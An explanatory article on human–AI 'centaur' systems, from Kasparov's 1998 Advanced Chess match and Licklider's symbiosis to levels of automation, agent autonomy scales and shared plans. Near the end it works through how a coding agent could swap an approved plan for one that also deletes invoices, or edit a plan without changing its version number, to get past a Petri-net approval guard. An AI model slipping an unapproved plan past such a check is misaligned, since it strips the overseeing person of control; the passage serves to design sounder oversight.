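# Human–AI centaur systems: who decides, who executes and who counts as the agent

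## What is a human–AI centaur?

In June 1998 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a six-game match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, and each player had a personal computer beside the board. The computers held a database of past games and an engine, a program that plays chess. Each player had one hour for all his moves in a game and could spend as much of it as he liked consulting the computer. On the second day, as Crowther (1998) reported in *THE WEEK IN CHESS 188*, Kasparov waited several minutes for the engine to analyse a line, decided the analysis wasn't helping, and played a move on intuition. Late in the fifth game he kept consulting the engine when Crowther thought he should have played the position himself, and he probably lost a game he could have drawn as a result.

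A human–AI centaur is a human and a machine working on one task, where the human frames the problem and holds final authority, and the machine does most of the calculating or acting. Framing the problem means choosing the goal, the constraints and what will count as success. The name comes from the creature in Greek myth with a man's head and torso on a horse's body. The best-known early examples were chess players working with engines, but the term applies to other tasks too. A programmer who tells an AI system what to build, watches it work and decides whether to keep the result forms a centaur with that system.

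### From symbiosis to "advanced chess"

The idea is much older than the match. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise. The experimenters had all defined their terms differently, so he calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, and then learned what he wanted from them in a few seconds. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the log led him to propose in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that machines should do the preparation and leave the insight to people.

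In the partnership Licklider imagined, people would set the goals and criteria, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results. They would also step in when something very improbable happened and the program had no routine for it. Computers would do the "routinizable" work, such as turning a hypothesis into a model, testing it against data and plotting the graphs. Licklider also wanted people to use computers while they were still working out what the problem was. Computers in 1960 could only solve problems that someone had fully specified beforehand, and he thought many problems were too hard to specify without a computer's help.

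He distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man", borrowing a phrase, the machine only extends the person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the direction. At the other extreme were systems that engineers had intended to automate completely but couldn't. People remained in these systems "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the machine could not.

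Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last forever. He conceded that machines would probably eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. Licklider estimated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

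In *FROM AUGMENTATION TO SYMBIOSIS*, a review of six decades of this work, Tong (2026) contrasts Licklider with the engineer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart's 1962 report treated the computer as one part of a system for raising human capability, together with language, methods and training. Tong sees this contrast as the start of a long argument over whether designers should build teammates or tools, and says Licklider favoured co-equal teammates. That goes somewhat further than Licklider's 1960 paper, which described thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague but expected the machine to take "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

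Chess players came to the idea separately. In 1985 Ingo Althöfer, a German tournament player who had studied mathematics, noticed that chess computers played aimlessly when an opponent kept the position closed, and he wondered what would happen if somebody gave them a plan. *The "Dreihirn"* (German for "triple brain"; Althöfer, 1985) describes his answer, a system that joined two commercial chess computers to one human coordinator. For every move, the coordinator entered the position into both computers and played one of the two moves they displayed. He could not play a move of his own, and if the computers agreed on a move, he had to play it.

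Five years before León, the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge included human–computer chess teams in a list of research projects in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* (1993). He observed that programs could already beat almost everyone, and asked how much work had gone into what a human could do with that power. He hoped that letting such teams into tournaments would spur research on amplifying human intelligence, much as letting computers in had spurred research on AI.

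Kasparov was not the first, though he calls the León match his brainchild and his version became the famous one. He had lost to IBM's Deep Blue the year before. Computers are good at what humans find hard in chess, and vice versa, so he wanted them to play as partners. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the engine removed the fear of a tactical blunder, an oversight that loses material or the game within a few moves, so the players could concentrate on strategy. He named the format "Advanced Chess". He remembers each player running the software of his choice, but Crowther reported that both men used identical machines with the same engine, Fritz 5. Crowther's account is probably more reliable because he wrote it the week of the match.

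Crowther doubted that the format could ever be more than an interesting exhibition. Polhill (1998), writing as a retired colonel in the *Independent*'s *CHESS* column, suggested that a world champion who needs a computer to help him think should consider retiring.

### Where the word came from

There is little evidence that Kasparov coined the word "centaur", though writers often credit him with it too. O'Toole (2026), in *centaur / reverse centaur*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the chess sense to a Usenet discussion of December 2001. One poster recommended a feature of the Fritz software for "Centaur/Advanced chess", a second asked what that was, and a third explained the myth and the analogy. The first poster evidently expected readers to know the term, so it must have been in circulation already. In February 2003 the *New York Times* reported that the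 chess publisher ChessBase kept a "Centaur Room" on its site for people who wanted to team up with their computers. Nobody in the thread found that Kasparov, who called the practice "advanced chess", had used the word first.

O'Toole then found older uses of "centaur" for a being half human and half machine, beginning with a 1929 book by the novelist Booth Tarkington. Wilton (2026), who had started the discussion, concluded that the sense did not originate in chess. The same discussion includes a 2021 use of "reverse centaur" by Spyridon Samothrakis, for an economy in which badly paid humans help machines. This is close to the failed automation that Licklider described sixty years earlier.

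The word "centaur" has other uses. Swartout, in *Virtual Humans as Centaurs*, points out that the mythical centaur is a single creature and not a team, and proposes stretching the term to cover hybrids. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, reserve it for a merger of that kind, as when two businesses become one company instead of forming a partnership. For them, a centaur is a model that has absorbed human intuition in training, so that people's input changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Kasparov and his PC would not qualify, since nothing he did at the board altered Fritz. Military planners have used the word more in the team sense. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued for "centaur" weapons systems that would require human control. "Centaur" is also the name of an unrelated language model, which researchers trained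 to predict how people behave in psychology experiments.

### Five jobs that make up agency

It is hard to say whether the man or the machine was really playing in León, because "agency", the capacity to act for a purpose, involves several jobs that different parties can hold. These include setting the goal, proposing actions, choosing among the proposals, carrying out the choice, and checking the result. The table shows who held each of these jobs in León and in Althöfer's triple brain.

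| Job | León, 1998 | Triple brain, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The player, who wants to win and picks the plan | The coordinator, who preferred the sharper move |
| Proposing actions | The player and the engine | The two computers only |
| Choosing among them | The player | The coordinator, when the computers differed |
| Carrying out the choice | The player moves the piece | The coordinator moves the piece |
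| Checking | The engine tests the player's ideas, and the player judges the engine's lines | The coordinator, with no third move to fall back on |

Some of these entries need qualifying. The rules of chess already defined winning, so the player's freedom to set goals lay in choosing a plan, such as attacking on one side, trading pieces or aiming for a certain kind of endgame. Carrying out the choice is trivial in chess, since it only means moving a piece. Most of the work is the calculation before the move, and in León the engine did much of that. The balance is quite different in other kinds of work. An AI system that writes software both proposes actions and carries them out, and it may take thousands of steps between one human decision and the next.

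In León, Kasparov relied on the engine to catch his tactical errors, and on the second day he also noticed the engine performing poorly. Checking the engine is part of oversight, which means watching the work with both the knowledge and the power to correct or stop it. Kasparov had the power because he moved the pieces, and he had the knowledge because in 1998 he could still see when an engine had misjudged a position.

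Althöfer's experiment shows how much a person choosing between moves depends on the computers that propose them. He printed the complete record of one game, against a club player named Axel Boldt, with both computers' suggestions beside each move. The computers agreed on 12 of the 33 moves, which left the coordinator nothing to decide, and he chose between two suggestions on the other 21. On move 28 he chose a knight move, overlooking that Boldt could answer with a queen sacrifice, and he lost. The other suggestion, a queen move, would have left the position unclear. The triple brain is a borderline centaur because the human made the final choice on most moves but, under his own rules, could never reject both suggestions.

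The division of work can also change while the team is still called a centaur. In later computer-assisted chess, the human often contributed little chess judgement and mainly decided which engine to trust when the engines disagreed. A program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Althöfer had intended from the start for a program to eventually take over this coordinating role, and used a human only because he did not yet know what criteria the program should use.

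As a working definition, an agent is something that pursues goals by acting on what it perceives. Kasparov at the board clearly qualifies. Fritz 5 might, since it takes in a position and returns a move that tends towards winning, though in León it did not make the moves itself. Perhaps the pair also qualifies, because together they took in the board, had an aim and made moves. The definition may be too loose if it admits all three so easily, and later sections test it.

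### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a centaur performs well depends on what it is compared with. Let *H*, *M* and *T* be the scores of the human alone, the machine alone and the two together. The team shows augmentation if it does better than the human alone (*T* > *H*), and synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone (*T* > max(*H*, *M*)). For example, if the human scores 60 out of 100 on a task, the machine scores 80 and the team scores 75, there is augmentation but no synergy, because the team scores 15 points more than the human but 5 points less than the machine.

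The two measures can give different results only when the machine is the stronger partner. If the scores were swapped, with the human at 80 and the machine at 60, any team that beat the human would also beat the machine. In 1960, when computers could do little thinking by themselves, the distinction would hardly have mattered. With the original scores, a hospital that had only the human gains 15 points by using the pair, but one that could have run the machine alone loses 5. Tong calls this shortfall against the machine "negative synergy". The hospital may still have good reasons to keep the human, such as needing someone to answer for the decision, but the score does not measure them.

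In *CHESS BY COMPUTER*, the chess researcher Tony Marsland (1986) saw the game as a way to test for synergy, meaning whether a human with a machine can make better decisions than either alone, because ratings and standard tests measure the quality of chess decisions objectively. The preliminary experiments he mentions had shown that computers steady human players and protect them from impulsive errors. These results are evidence of augmentation, but they leave open whether the human added anything to the computer.

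The León match also left open whether a centaur plays better than its engine alone, because no engine played alone there. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but when both had engines, their six games ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the change to the machine cancelling his advantage in calculation. He may well be right, though ten games are few. Even so, the match compared only two players who each had an engine, and both could have played worse than the engine alone.

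## Which decisions stay with the human and which go to the machine?

In León the players could decide every move themselves, because a chess game lasts only a few dozen moves. A person working with a machine that takes thousands of steps has to keep some decisions and hand over the rest. In the usual loop, the human sets a goal and some limits, and the machine makes a plan, carries it out and reports back. The human then reviews the report and either accepts the result or redirects the work.

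### Supervisory control

Engineers who worked on remote-controlled undersea arms in the 1970s used the term "supervisory control" for a way of sharing work between a person and a machine. The machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person watches from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over the controls. The engineers wanted something between a diver and a fully autonomous robot, because divers were reaching the limit of safe working depth and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do a one-off job alone.

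T. L. Brooks, then writing a thesis at MIT, was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved a mechanical arm onto the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short list of commands. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it again. When the nut came free, the program ended and the operator had control again. The operator could also interrupt the program by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick. Here the operator chose the nut and the method, and the program determined only how many turns to make.

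An operator could hand over much more or much less than this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described the possibilities as ten levels of automation. Their table ran to three pages, and people usually quote it in a shortened form like this one:

1. The human does the whole job.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
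4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human.
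10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human.

The levels measure different things, though they look like one scale. Levels 1 to 4 differ in who comes up with the options. If the human does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards the computer acts regardless, and the levels differ mainly in how much the human finds out afterwards. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the list more seriously than expected.

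A single level of automation describes a whole job, even when a computer does one part and a human another. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assigned a separate level to each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Kasparov's side of the León match would score high on analysis, because the engine calculated so many of the lines, and low on deciding and acting. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, might score high on all four and still leave a human to decide whether to release the program.

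The four functions leave out setting the goal and checking the result. This omission matters little when describing an autopilot, whose goal rarely changes in flight, but these two tasks may be the main things the human does in a centaur.

### Levels for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by what the user does. They imagine a user asking the same agent, at each of five levels of autonomy, for help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the US since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

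| User's role | How the work goes | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. | The user controls everything throughout. |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. |
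| 3. Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user which topics to explore further. | The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4. Approver | The agent plans alone and picks the data. It asks for passwords and for approval of certain actions. | The user approves or rejects what the agent brings up. |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. | The user can only switch the agent off. |

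León was close to level 1. Level 5 hardly counts as a centaur, because the user writes the request and can stop the agent but cannot correct it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the model and its tools are the same in every row. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple calculating program run all day unsupervised. This seems right, but the test they propose for an agent's level of autonomy doesn't separate the two. A tester would run the agent without help, then add human involvement until the agent did the task well enough. The least involvement that sufficed would set the level. The test would give the same level to an agent that needs a human because its developer built it to ask and one that needs a human because it can't do the task alone.

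Others have adopted the scheme anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to help sort organisations' own agents by risk, and requires stricter controls at the higher levels. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if the human approves everything as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its official level.

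An agent's level can also change. *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn a level separately for each class of task. At the lowest level the agent only suggests code, and at the highest it releases software under a policy that a human has set. The agent would automatically drop to a lower level if its results got worse, for instance after a change of model. The coding agent in *Hedwig* (2026) adjusts more gradually. It records which commands a developer approves or rejects and how the developer edits its proposals, then uses this record to write rules about when to ask. The agent is a prototype that its designers have not yet studied with users.

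*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about giving coding agents more autonomy. Developers mentioned reliable work most often, in 66 per cent of answers, but 59 per cent of answers mentioned limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to decide beforehand what the agent could access, change, delete or release, "without having to supervise every action".

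### A policy with two levels

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, has a formal version of this division. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an "option" as a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a condition for stopping. SUPERMAN's nut program has all three. It can start when the arm is on a nut, it turns and pulls, and it stops when the nut comes free.

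Suppose that each option pursues a subgoal *g*, and let *s* be the current state and *a* an action. The whole system then has these parts:

- The high-level policy, μ(*g* | *s*), is the probability of picking subgoal *g* in state *s*.
- The low-level policy, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), is the probability of taking action *a*, given the state and the subgoal.
- The stopping condition, β(*s*, *g*), is the probability that work on *g* ends in state *s*. Control then returns to the high-level policy, which picks again.

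In a centaur, the human acts as μ and the machine acts as π. Sutton and colleagues wrote about a single artificial agent that holds both policies, so their results apply to a centaur only as far as the human resembles μ.

One of these results shows that a high-level policy, however well it chooses, is limited to the options it is given. An agent moved through a grid of four rooms using options that each led to a hallway between two rooms. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options found the best policy in two rounds of calculation. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no plan using only these options could direct the agent to it, so the agent could reach it only by chance on its way to a hallway. Althöfer's coordinator had the same problem whenever neither computer displayed a good move.

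They also proved a theorem about interrupting subgoals. Let *Q*(*s*, *g*) be the expected reward from pursuing subgoal *g* until it ends, and *V*(*s*) the expected reward from letting the high-level policy choose again now. A system that interrupts whenever *V*(*s*) is greater than *Q*(*s*, *g*) does at least as well on average as one that always finishes what it started, and strictly better from any state that might lead to such an interruption.

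In their example, the agent had to cross an open space as fast as possible, using options that each led to one of seven landmarks. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark before turning towards the next. When it could switch early and cut the corners, it took 474, and the best possible route took 425. Interrupting therefore saved 126 of the 175 wasted steps.

This is a good argument for letting the human interrupt, but the theorem assumes that the high-level policy has access to *Q* and *V*. In the landmark example, the comparison also takes almost no computation, so a program can make it at every step. But a programmer deciding whether a coding agent should carry on has to read what it has done so far and judge whether the approach will work, which few people would do more than a handful of times in an afternoon.

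### Three choices and 2,000 actions

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers delete their accounts. She decides that "delete" means erasing the customer's data rather than just closing the account. She also decides to keep the invoices, because the tax office may want them. After reading the agent's report, she decides to release the feature. Between her first and last decisions, the agent takes 2,000 actions, such as opening files, editing them and running tests.

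By count, the human made 3 of 2,003 choices, or about 0.15 per cent. This treats opening a file as equal to deciding what "delete" means. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents for molecular research, suggests counting only the decisions that matter:

*R* = *N*(gate) / *N*(decision)

Here *N*(gate) is the number of points where the agent must stop for a human, and *N*(decision) is the number of consequential decisions in the whole job. If the agent had to stop for all three of the programmer's choices, and nine of its own 2,000 actions were consequential, *R* would be 3/12, or 25 per cent. The human's share is now more than a hundred times higher, although the agent's work hasn't changed. The result depends heavily on which decisions count as consequential, and *R* still gives all twelve equal weight.

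Another measure is how much worse the result would be if either side had chosen badly. Suppose the finished feature is worth 100 points to the shop, clumsy code that does what the programmer wanted is worth 80, and excellent code for the wrong kind of deletion is worth 10. On these invented figures, bad choices by the programmer would lose 90 points and bad choices by the agent would lose 20, which fits the intuition that she decided most of what mattered. The losses add up to more than 100 because a good result needs good choices from both.

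These figures depend on which mistakes we imagine. If the clumsy code also wiped the invoices, it could be worth less than nothing, and the agent's actions would matter more than hers. The measure also doesn't account for how she made her choices. If the agent had recommended erasing the data and she had just clicked "yes", she would get the same 90 points.

Both counting and weighing can miss decisions that people made before the job began. In a case study on alloys, *MatHarness* (2026) separates human interventions in an AI research system that must be repeated in each new run from corrections that people made once and saved for later runs, such as a safeguard on which computer processes the system may kill. It treats only the repeated interventions as the true measure of autonomy, because the effort per run of making the saved corrections shrinks towards zero over many runs. That makes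 sense for measuring how much work the system leaves to people, but it understates how much they decide, since a saved safeguard rules out actions in every later run.

### When the goal is vague

So far the programmer has handled strategy and the agent execution, but her instructions didn't cover customers' product reviews. The agent has to erase the reviews, keep them, or keep them without the customers' names. Whatever it does becomes the shop's policy, and that choice is somewhere among the 2,000 actions.

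The research request that Feng and colleagues use is vaguer still. At level 4 the agent chooses its own research questions and datasets, and ignores articles it can't open. It then asks the user to confirm only the format, a casual document with bullet points. Employment data would lead to a very different report from productivity data, so by choosing the data the agent has largely decided what "economic impact" means.

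Feng and colleagues ask where long-term planning ends and short-term planning begins, and they warn that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

There may be no natural line between the decisions a human should keep and those a machine can take over. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone. Flying is a way to carry out the decision to go, but it is also a strategy that the smaller choices carry out. Someone afraid of flying would want to decide personally whether to fly or drive, while someone else might gladly leave that to an assistant.

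Whoever controls the stopping condition, β, determines when the human gets to choose again. SUPERMAN's operator wrote that condition into the program. A level 4 agent stops for the approvals that the user listed in advance, but otherwise it judges for itself whether it is stuck or needs permission, so it partly decides which decisions the human gets to make.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, considers assistants that also start work without being asked. In one example, an assistant notices a critical warning from a system at the user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first, unless one of the messages says that a child is on the way to hospital. The assistant has to judge whether to interrupt, wait or stay silent, with no instruction from that day to guide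 it. In terms of the two-level policy, it now picks many of the subgoals as well. It acts on the user's behalf under what Ferreira calls a mandate, a standing permission that the user can withdraw, so the user keeps final authority even though the machine does much of the framing.

One possible rule is that the machine can make a decision, even a large one, if the human would accept every result it could plausibly choose. Otherwise the human should make it, even if it looks like a detail. This rule might be more useful than "strategy for the human, execution for the machine", but it is hard to apply in advance, because the programmer may not know that she cares about the reviews until somebody asks.

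### Separate partners or one system

Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025), in *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI*, argue that some systems don't fit these schemes, which all try to give each decision to one partner or the other. In a multi-agent system, people and programs stay separate, make their own decisions and cooperate through agreed rules. In what they call a "Centaurian" system, the human and artificial parts depend on each other and form a single decision-maker. A multi-agent system adapts by changing how its members work together, while a Centaurian system changes the parts themselves. Their term is narrower than "centaur" as defined earlier, which covers both kinds.

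Real systems can mix multi-agent and Centaurian designs. Borghoff and colleagues describe a mostly multi-agent system in which a swarm of robots works with a satellite control unit, a language model and human operators. They count the operators and the language model as a Centaurian unit when the operators review the model's suggestions, such as a new path around an obstacle. They also expect some systems to switch between the two designs, with separate partners for routine work and closer integration when something unfamiliar comes up.

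Another of their examples is a step called "Assign Task", which can go ahead only when a language model has supplied a plan and a human has approved it. They present this as Centaurian, but the example isn't very convincing. A bank vault that needs two keys also depends on both keyholders, who are still two people following a rule. The step would fit their own description of a multi-agent system, because the partners stay separate and a clear protocol connects them.

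The online shop would be a better example if the programmer had never thought about invoices. Suppose the agent, while reading the code, finds them in the same database table as the customer's address and asks what to do with them. She tells it to keep them, and it redesigns the deletion around her answer. She made the decision, but she wouldn't have known there was one to make without the agent, which needed her answer because it lacked information about the shop's obligations to the tax office.

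## How does shared state let the two coordinate?

The agent at the online shop could ask about the invoices because it had noticed that it didn't know what to do with them. But much of what partners need from each other is information they don't know they lack. The programmer may remember a phone call in which the shop's accountant asked for older records, and the agent may have seen a test fail because the monthly sales report uses customers' addresses. Neither will know what the other has learned unless the other passes it on.

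Shared state is a record of the task that both partners can read and change, such as a plan, a board position or a code repository, which holds a project's files and their history. If the partners relied on messages alone, after a few hours both would have to search a long conversation for the parts that were still true.

Chess needs little shared state, because the position on the board contains nearly everything that matters for the next move. Althöfer's coordinator maintained it by hand, entering each position into both computers. If he had mistyped a move, the computers would have kept suggesting moves for the wrong position. A software project needs more shared state, because the code doesn't show what the programmer means by "delete" or which parts she has checked.

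### What partners need to know about each other

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the example of two pianists playing a Mozart duet. They must play the same piece and match each other's timing and loudness. Both require common ground, which is what each pianist knows and can assume the other knows.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended this work on conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They call an activity joint when the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on the others. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end are only working in parallel.

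Joint activity in this sense has three requirements. Each party must be able to predict roughly what the others will do and how long it will take. They must keep enough common ground to understand short messages, as when a relay runner hears "stick" and knows the baton is coming. Each must also be able to redirect the others when conditions change.

A companion article, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004), applies these requirements to machines. It adds a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. It also describes how an aircraft's automatic controls may compensate for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew, until the controls reach their limit and the pilots suddenly have to take over a plane that is hard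 to handle. In another of its examples, an agent that adapts to its user's habits may become harder to predict, so improving one aspect of coordination can worsen another.

Common ground can also fail without anyone noticing. In one of Klein and colleagues' examples, a speaker named Gary asked an assistant to send his colleague Dave "the presentation" for a talk in Vienna. Gary meant the slides and the handouts for an exercise, but the assistant sent only the slides. Dave didn't know the handouts existed, so he didn't ask for them, and Gary took this to mean Dave had everything. They discovered the gap the day before Dave was due to leave.

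The same thing could happen at the shop. The programmer might assume the agent knows that product reviews show customers' names. If it doesn't, it has no reason to ask about them, and she may take the lack of questions as a good sign.

Writing everything down in one place helps only if the other partner reads it. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and Bradshaw's team observed, somebody entered a critical event on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed the entry, so he telephoned to make sure. For a message to work, the recipient has to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it. If the recipient acts sensibly, the sender can usually infer the earlier steps, but an entry on a display doesn't show that the recipient has taken any of them.

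### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Airline crews have a shared record that works well. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes the one that the crew of an MD-80 airliner use when preparing to land. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, wrote it after watching more than 100 flights from the cockpit. As the plane slows down, the crew extend panels called slats and flaps, which enlarge the wings so they produce enough lift at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. Below that speed, the plane gets too close to a stall, in which the wings abruptly lose lift.

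About half an hour before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a gauge and finds the card for that weight in a booklet. At 122,000 pounds, the minimum speed is 227 knots with the slats and flaps in and 177 with only the slats out, and the landing speed with full flaps is 128. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial. Later, when the needle gets close to a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next slat or flap setting.

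Neither pilot has to remember the number 177 during the busiest part of the flight, because they looked it up when they had time and stored it where they would need it. Hutchins argues that the bugs replace a memory task with a simpler one, judging whether a needle is near a marker, and don't improve the pilots' own memories. In his view, the cockpit as a whole does the remembering. This is close to the philosophical idea of the extended mind, but even someone who thinks that only pilots remember things can accept that the bugs make their task simpler.

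The crew can also check the record. Before landing, each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card. The card shows the weight beside the speeds, and the weight gauge is a few inches above it, so either pilot can notice a wrong card. A coding agent's plan could allow the same kind of check if it listed each step next to the assumption behind it, for example "empty this table" next to "it contains no invoices".

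But the checks wouldn't catch a faulty gauge, because the card and both sets of bugs would match and all be wrong. Hutchins acknowledges that his account is somewhat stylised. He based it on airline manuals and his own observations, and he didn't measure how often crews would make mistakes without the bugs.

### A blackboard for separate programs

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to make several programs work on one task. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon University that answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and interpreted 90 per cent of test sentences correctly.

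Hearsay-II consisted of about a dozen programs, called knowledge sources, that each handled one part of the job, such as finding syllables or checking grammar. Each program started work when a suitable entry appeared in a common store, the blackboard, and wrote its guesses there rather than calling another program directly.

When someone asked "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", one program divided the sound into short segments and posted them. The segments triggered a second program that posted likely syllables, and the syllables triggered a third that looked up words containing them, typically about 50 candidates for each position. Other programs joined words into phrases and tested whether they fitted the sound. A rating program scored each guess from 0 to 100, and a scheduler repeatedly chose the waiting job that looked most useful.

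The blackboard could hold contradictory guesses. If the sound was unclear, "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings" could both stay there with their ratings until other evidence favoured one. By contrast, a project plan or spreadsheet usually has only one entry per item, so a number that an agent guessed looks the same as one it found.

In principle, a person could be another knowledge source on such a blackboard. But no one could follow hundreds of changing guesses about two seconds of speech, so something would have to select which entries the person sees.

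### Three layers between the person and the work

Borghoff and colleagues, who distinguished multi-agent from Centaurian systems, assign this job to an observation layer, which translates messages and passes them between two other layers. The surface layer handles all contact with the outside, through screens, sensors and links to other software. The computation layer makes decisions and produces results.

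At the shop, the chat window would be on the surface and the agent's code edits would be computation. The observation layer would turn "keep the invoices" into a rule the agent can apply, and 2,000 actions into a report the programmer can read. If the report leaves out an action, she probably won't know it happened.

Borghoff and colleagues illustrate the scheme with two use cases. In one, a robot swarm, the satellite unit processes the data the robots collect, and the language model advises on which control algorithm to use and how to tune it. The swarm also uses a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to be hard to alter, for security and transparency.

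The other case is a "large action model" from the company Rabbit, which carries out spoken or typed requests in a person's apps and learns from each interaction. Borghoff and colleagues consider this a closer union of human and machine than the swarm. They may be right, but what the model has learned about the user is probably much harder to read or correct than a written plan. They report no measurements for either case.

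### A plan, an approval and a version number

A layer that carries messages still needs rules about when work may go ahead. Borghoff and colleagues write these rules as Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes in which several things can happen at once. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. A transition can fire when every place leading into it holds a token. When it fires, it removes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it leads to.

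Suppose the shop's net has three places, *Plan*, *Approval* and *Result*, and one transition, *Execute*, which needs one token from each of *Plan* and *Approval*. We write the token counts as (*p*, *a*, *r*). The agent posts a plan to erase customers' data but keep the invoices, which gives (1, 0, 0), so *Execute* cannot fire yet. The programmer approves the plan, which gives (1, 1, 0). *Execute* can now fire, which gives (0, 0, 1). Firing uses up the approval, so the next plan will need a new one.

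This simple net has a serious flaw because it can execute a plan the programmer didn't approve. Suppose that after she approves the plan, but before *Execute* fires, the agent replaces it with one that deletes the invoices too. The net still has one plan token and one approval token, so its state is still (1, 1, 0) and *Execute* can fire. The invoices can then be deleted even though she approved a plan that kept them.

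Coloured Petri nets can fix this, because their tokens carry data and their transitions can have a "guard", a condition that the data must meet. Suppose the plan token carries its version number *v*, and the approval token carries *w*, the number of the version the programmer approved. The guard on *Execute* is then *v* = *w*.

| What happens | Plan token | Approval tokens | Can *Execute* fire? |
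|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts a plan | 1 | none | No |
| The programmer approves it | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The agent changes the plan before it runs | 2 | 1 | No |
| The programmer approves the new plan | 2 | 1 and 2 | Yes, using approval 2 |
| *Execute* fires | none | 1 | No |

The old approval stays in the net but is harmless as long as no later plan is numbered 1. The software that stores the plan should assign the numbers, because an agent that could edit the plan without changing its number could bypass the guard.

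A plan can also become dangerous without changing. The programmer might approve version 2 on Monday, and on Tuesday a colleague might move the invoices into a table that the plan will empty. To catch this, the approval could also carry the version of the code she was looking at, and *Execute* could fire only if the code had not changed since. In a busy project she would then have to approve the same plan many times a day, so it would be better to check only the files the plan affects.

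No guard of this kind can tell whether she read version 2 before she approved it.

### Plans, repositories and task lists in agent tools

Current agent tools use many of these ideas, though usually without the diagrams. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a person and a team of AI agents share a web browser and a plan. The plan lists steps in ordinary language, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes in a chat, and the agents start only when the user accepts the plan.

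The plan is written in ordinary language because both the user and the agents can use it. A plan written as a computer program could describe more complicated work, but many users couldn't check it. While the agents work, a coordinating agent records in a progress ledger whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. If the plan needs to change, the user has to approve the new one.

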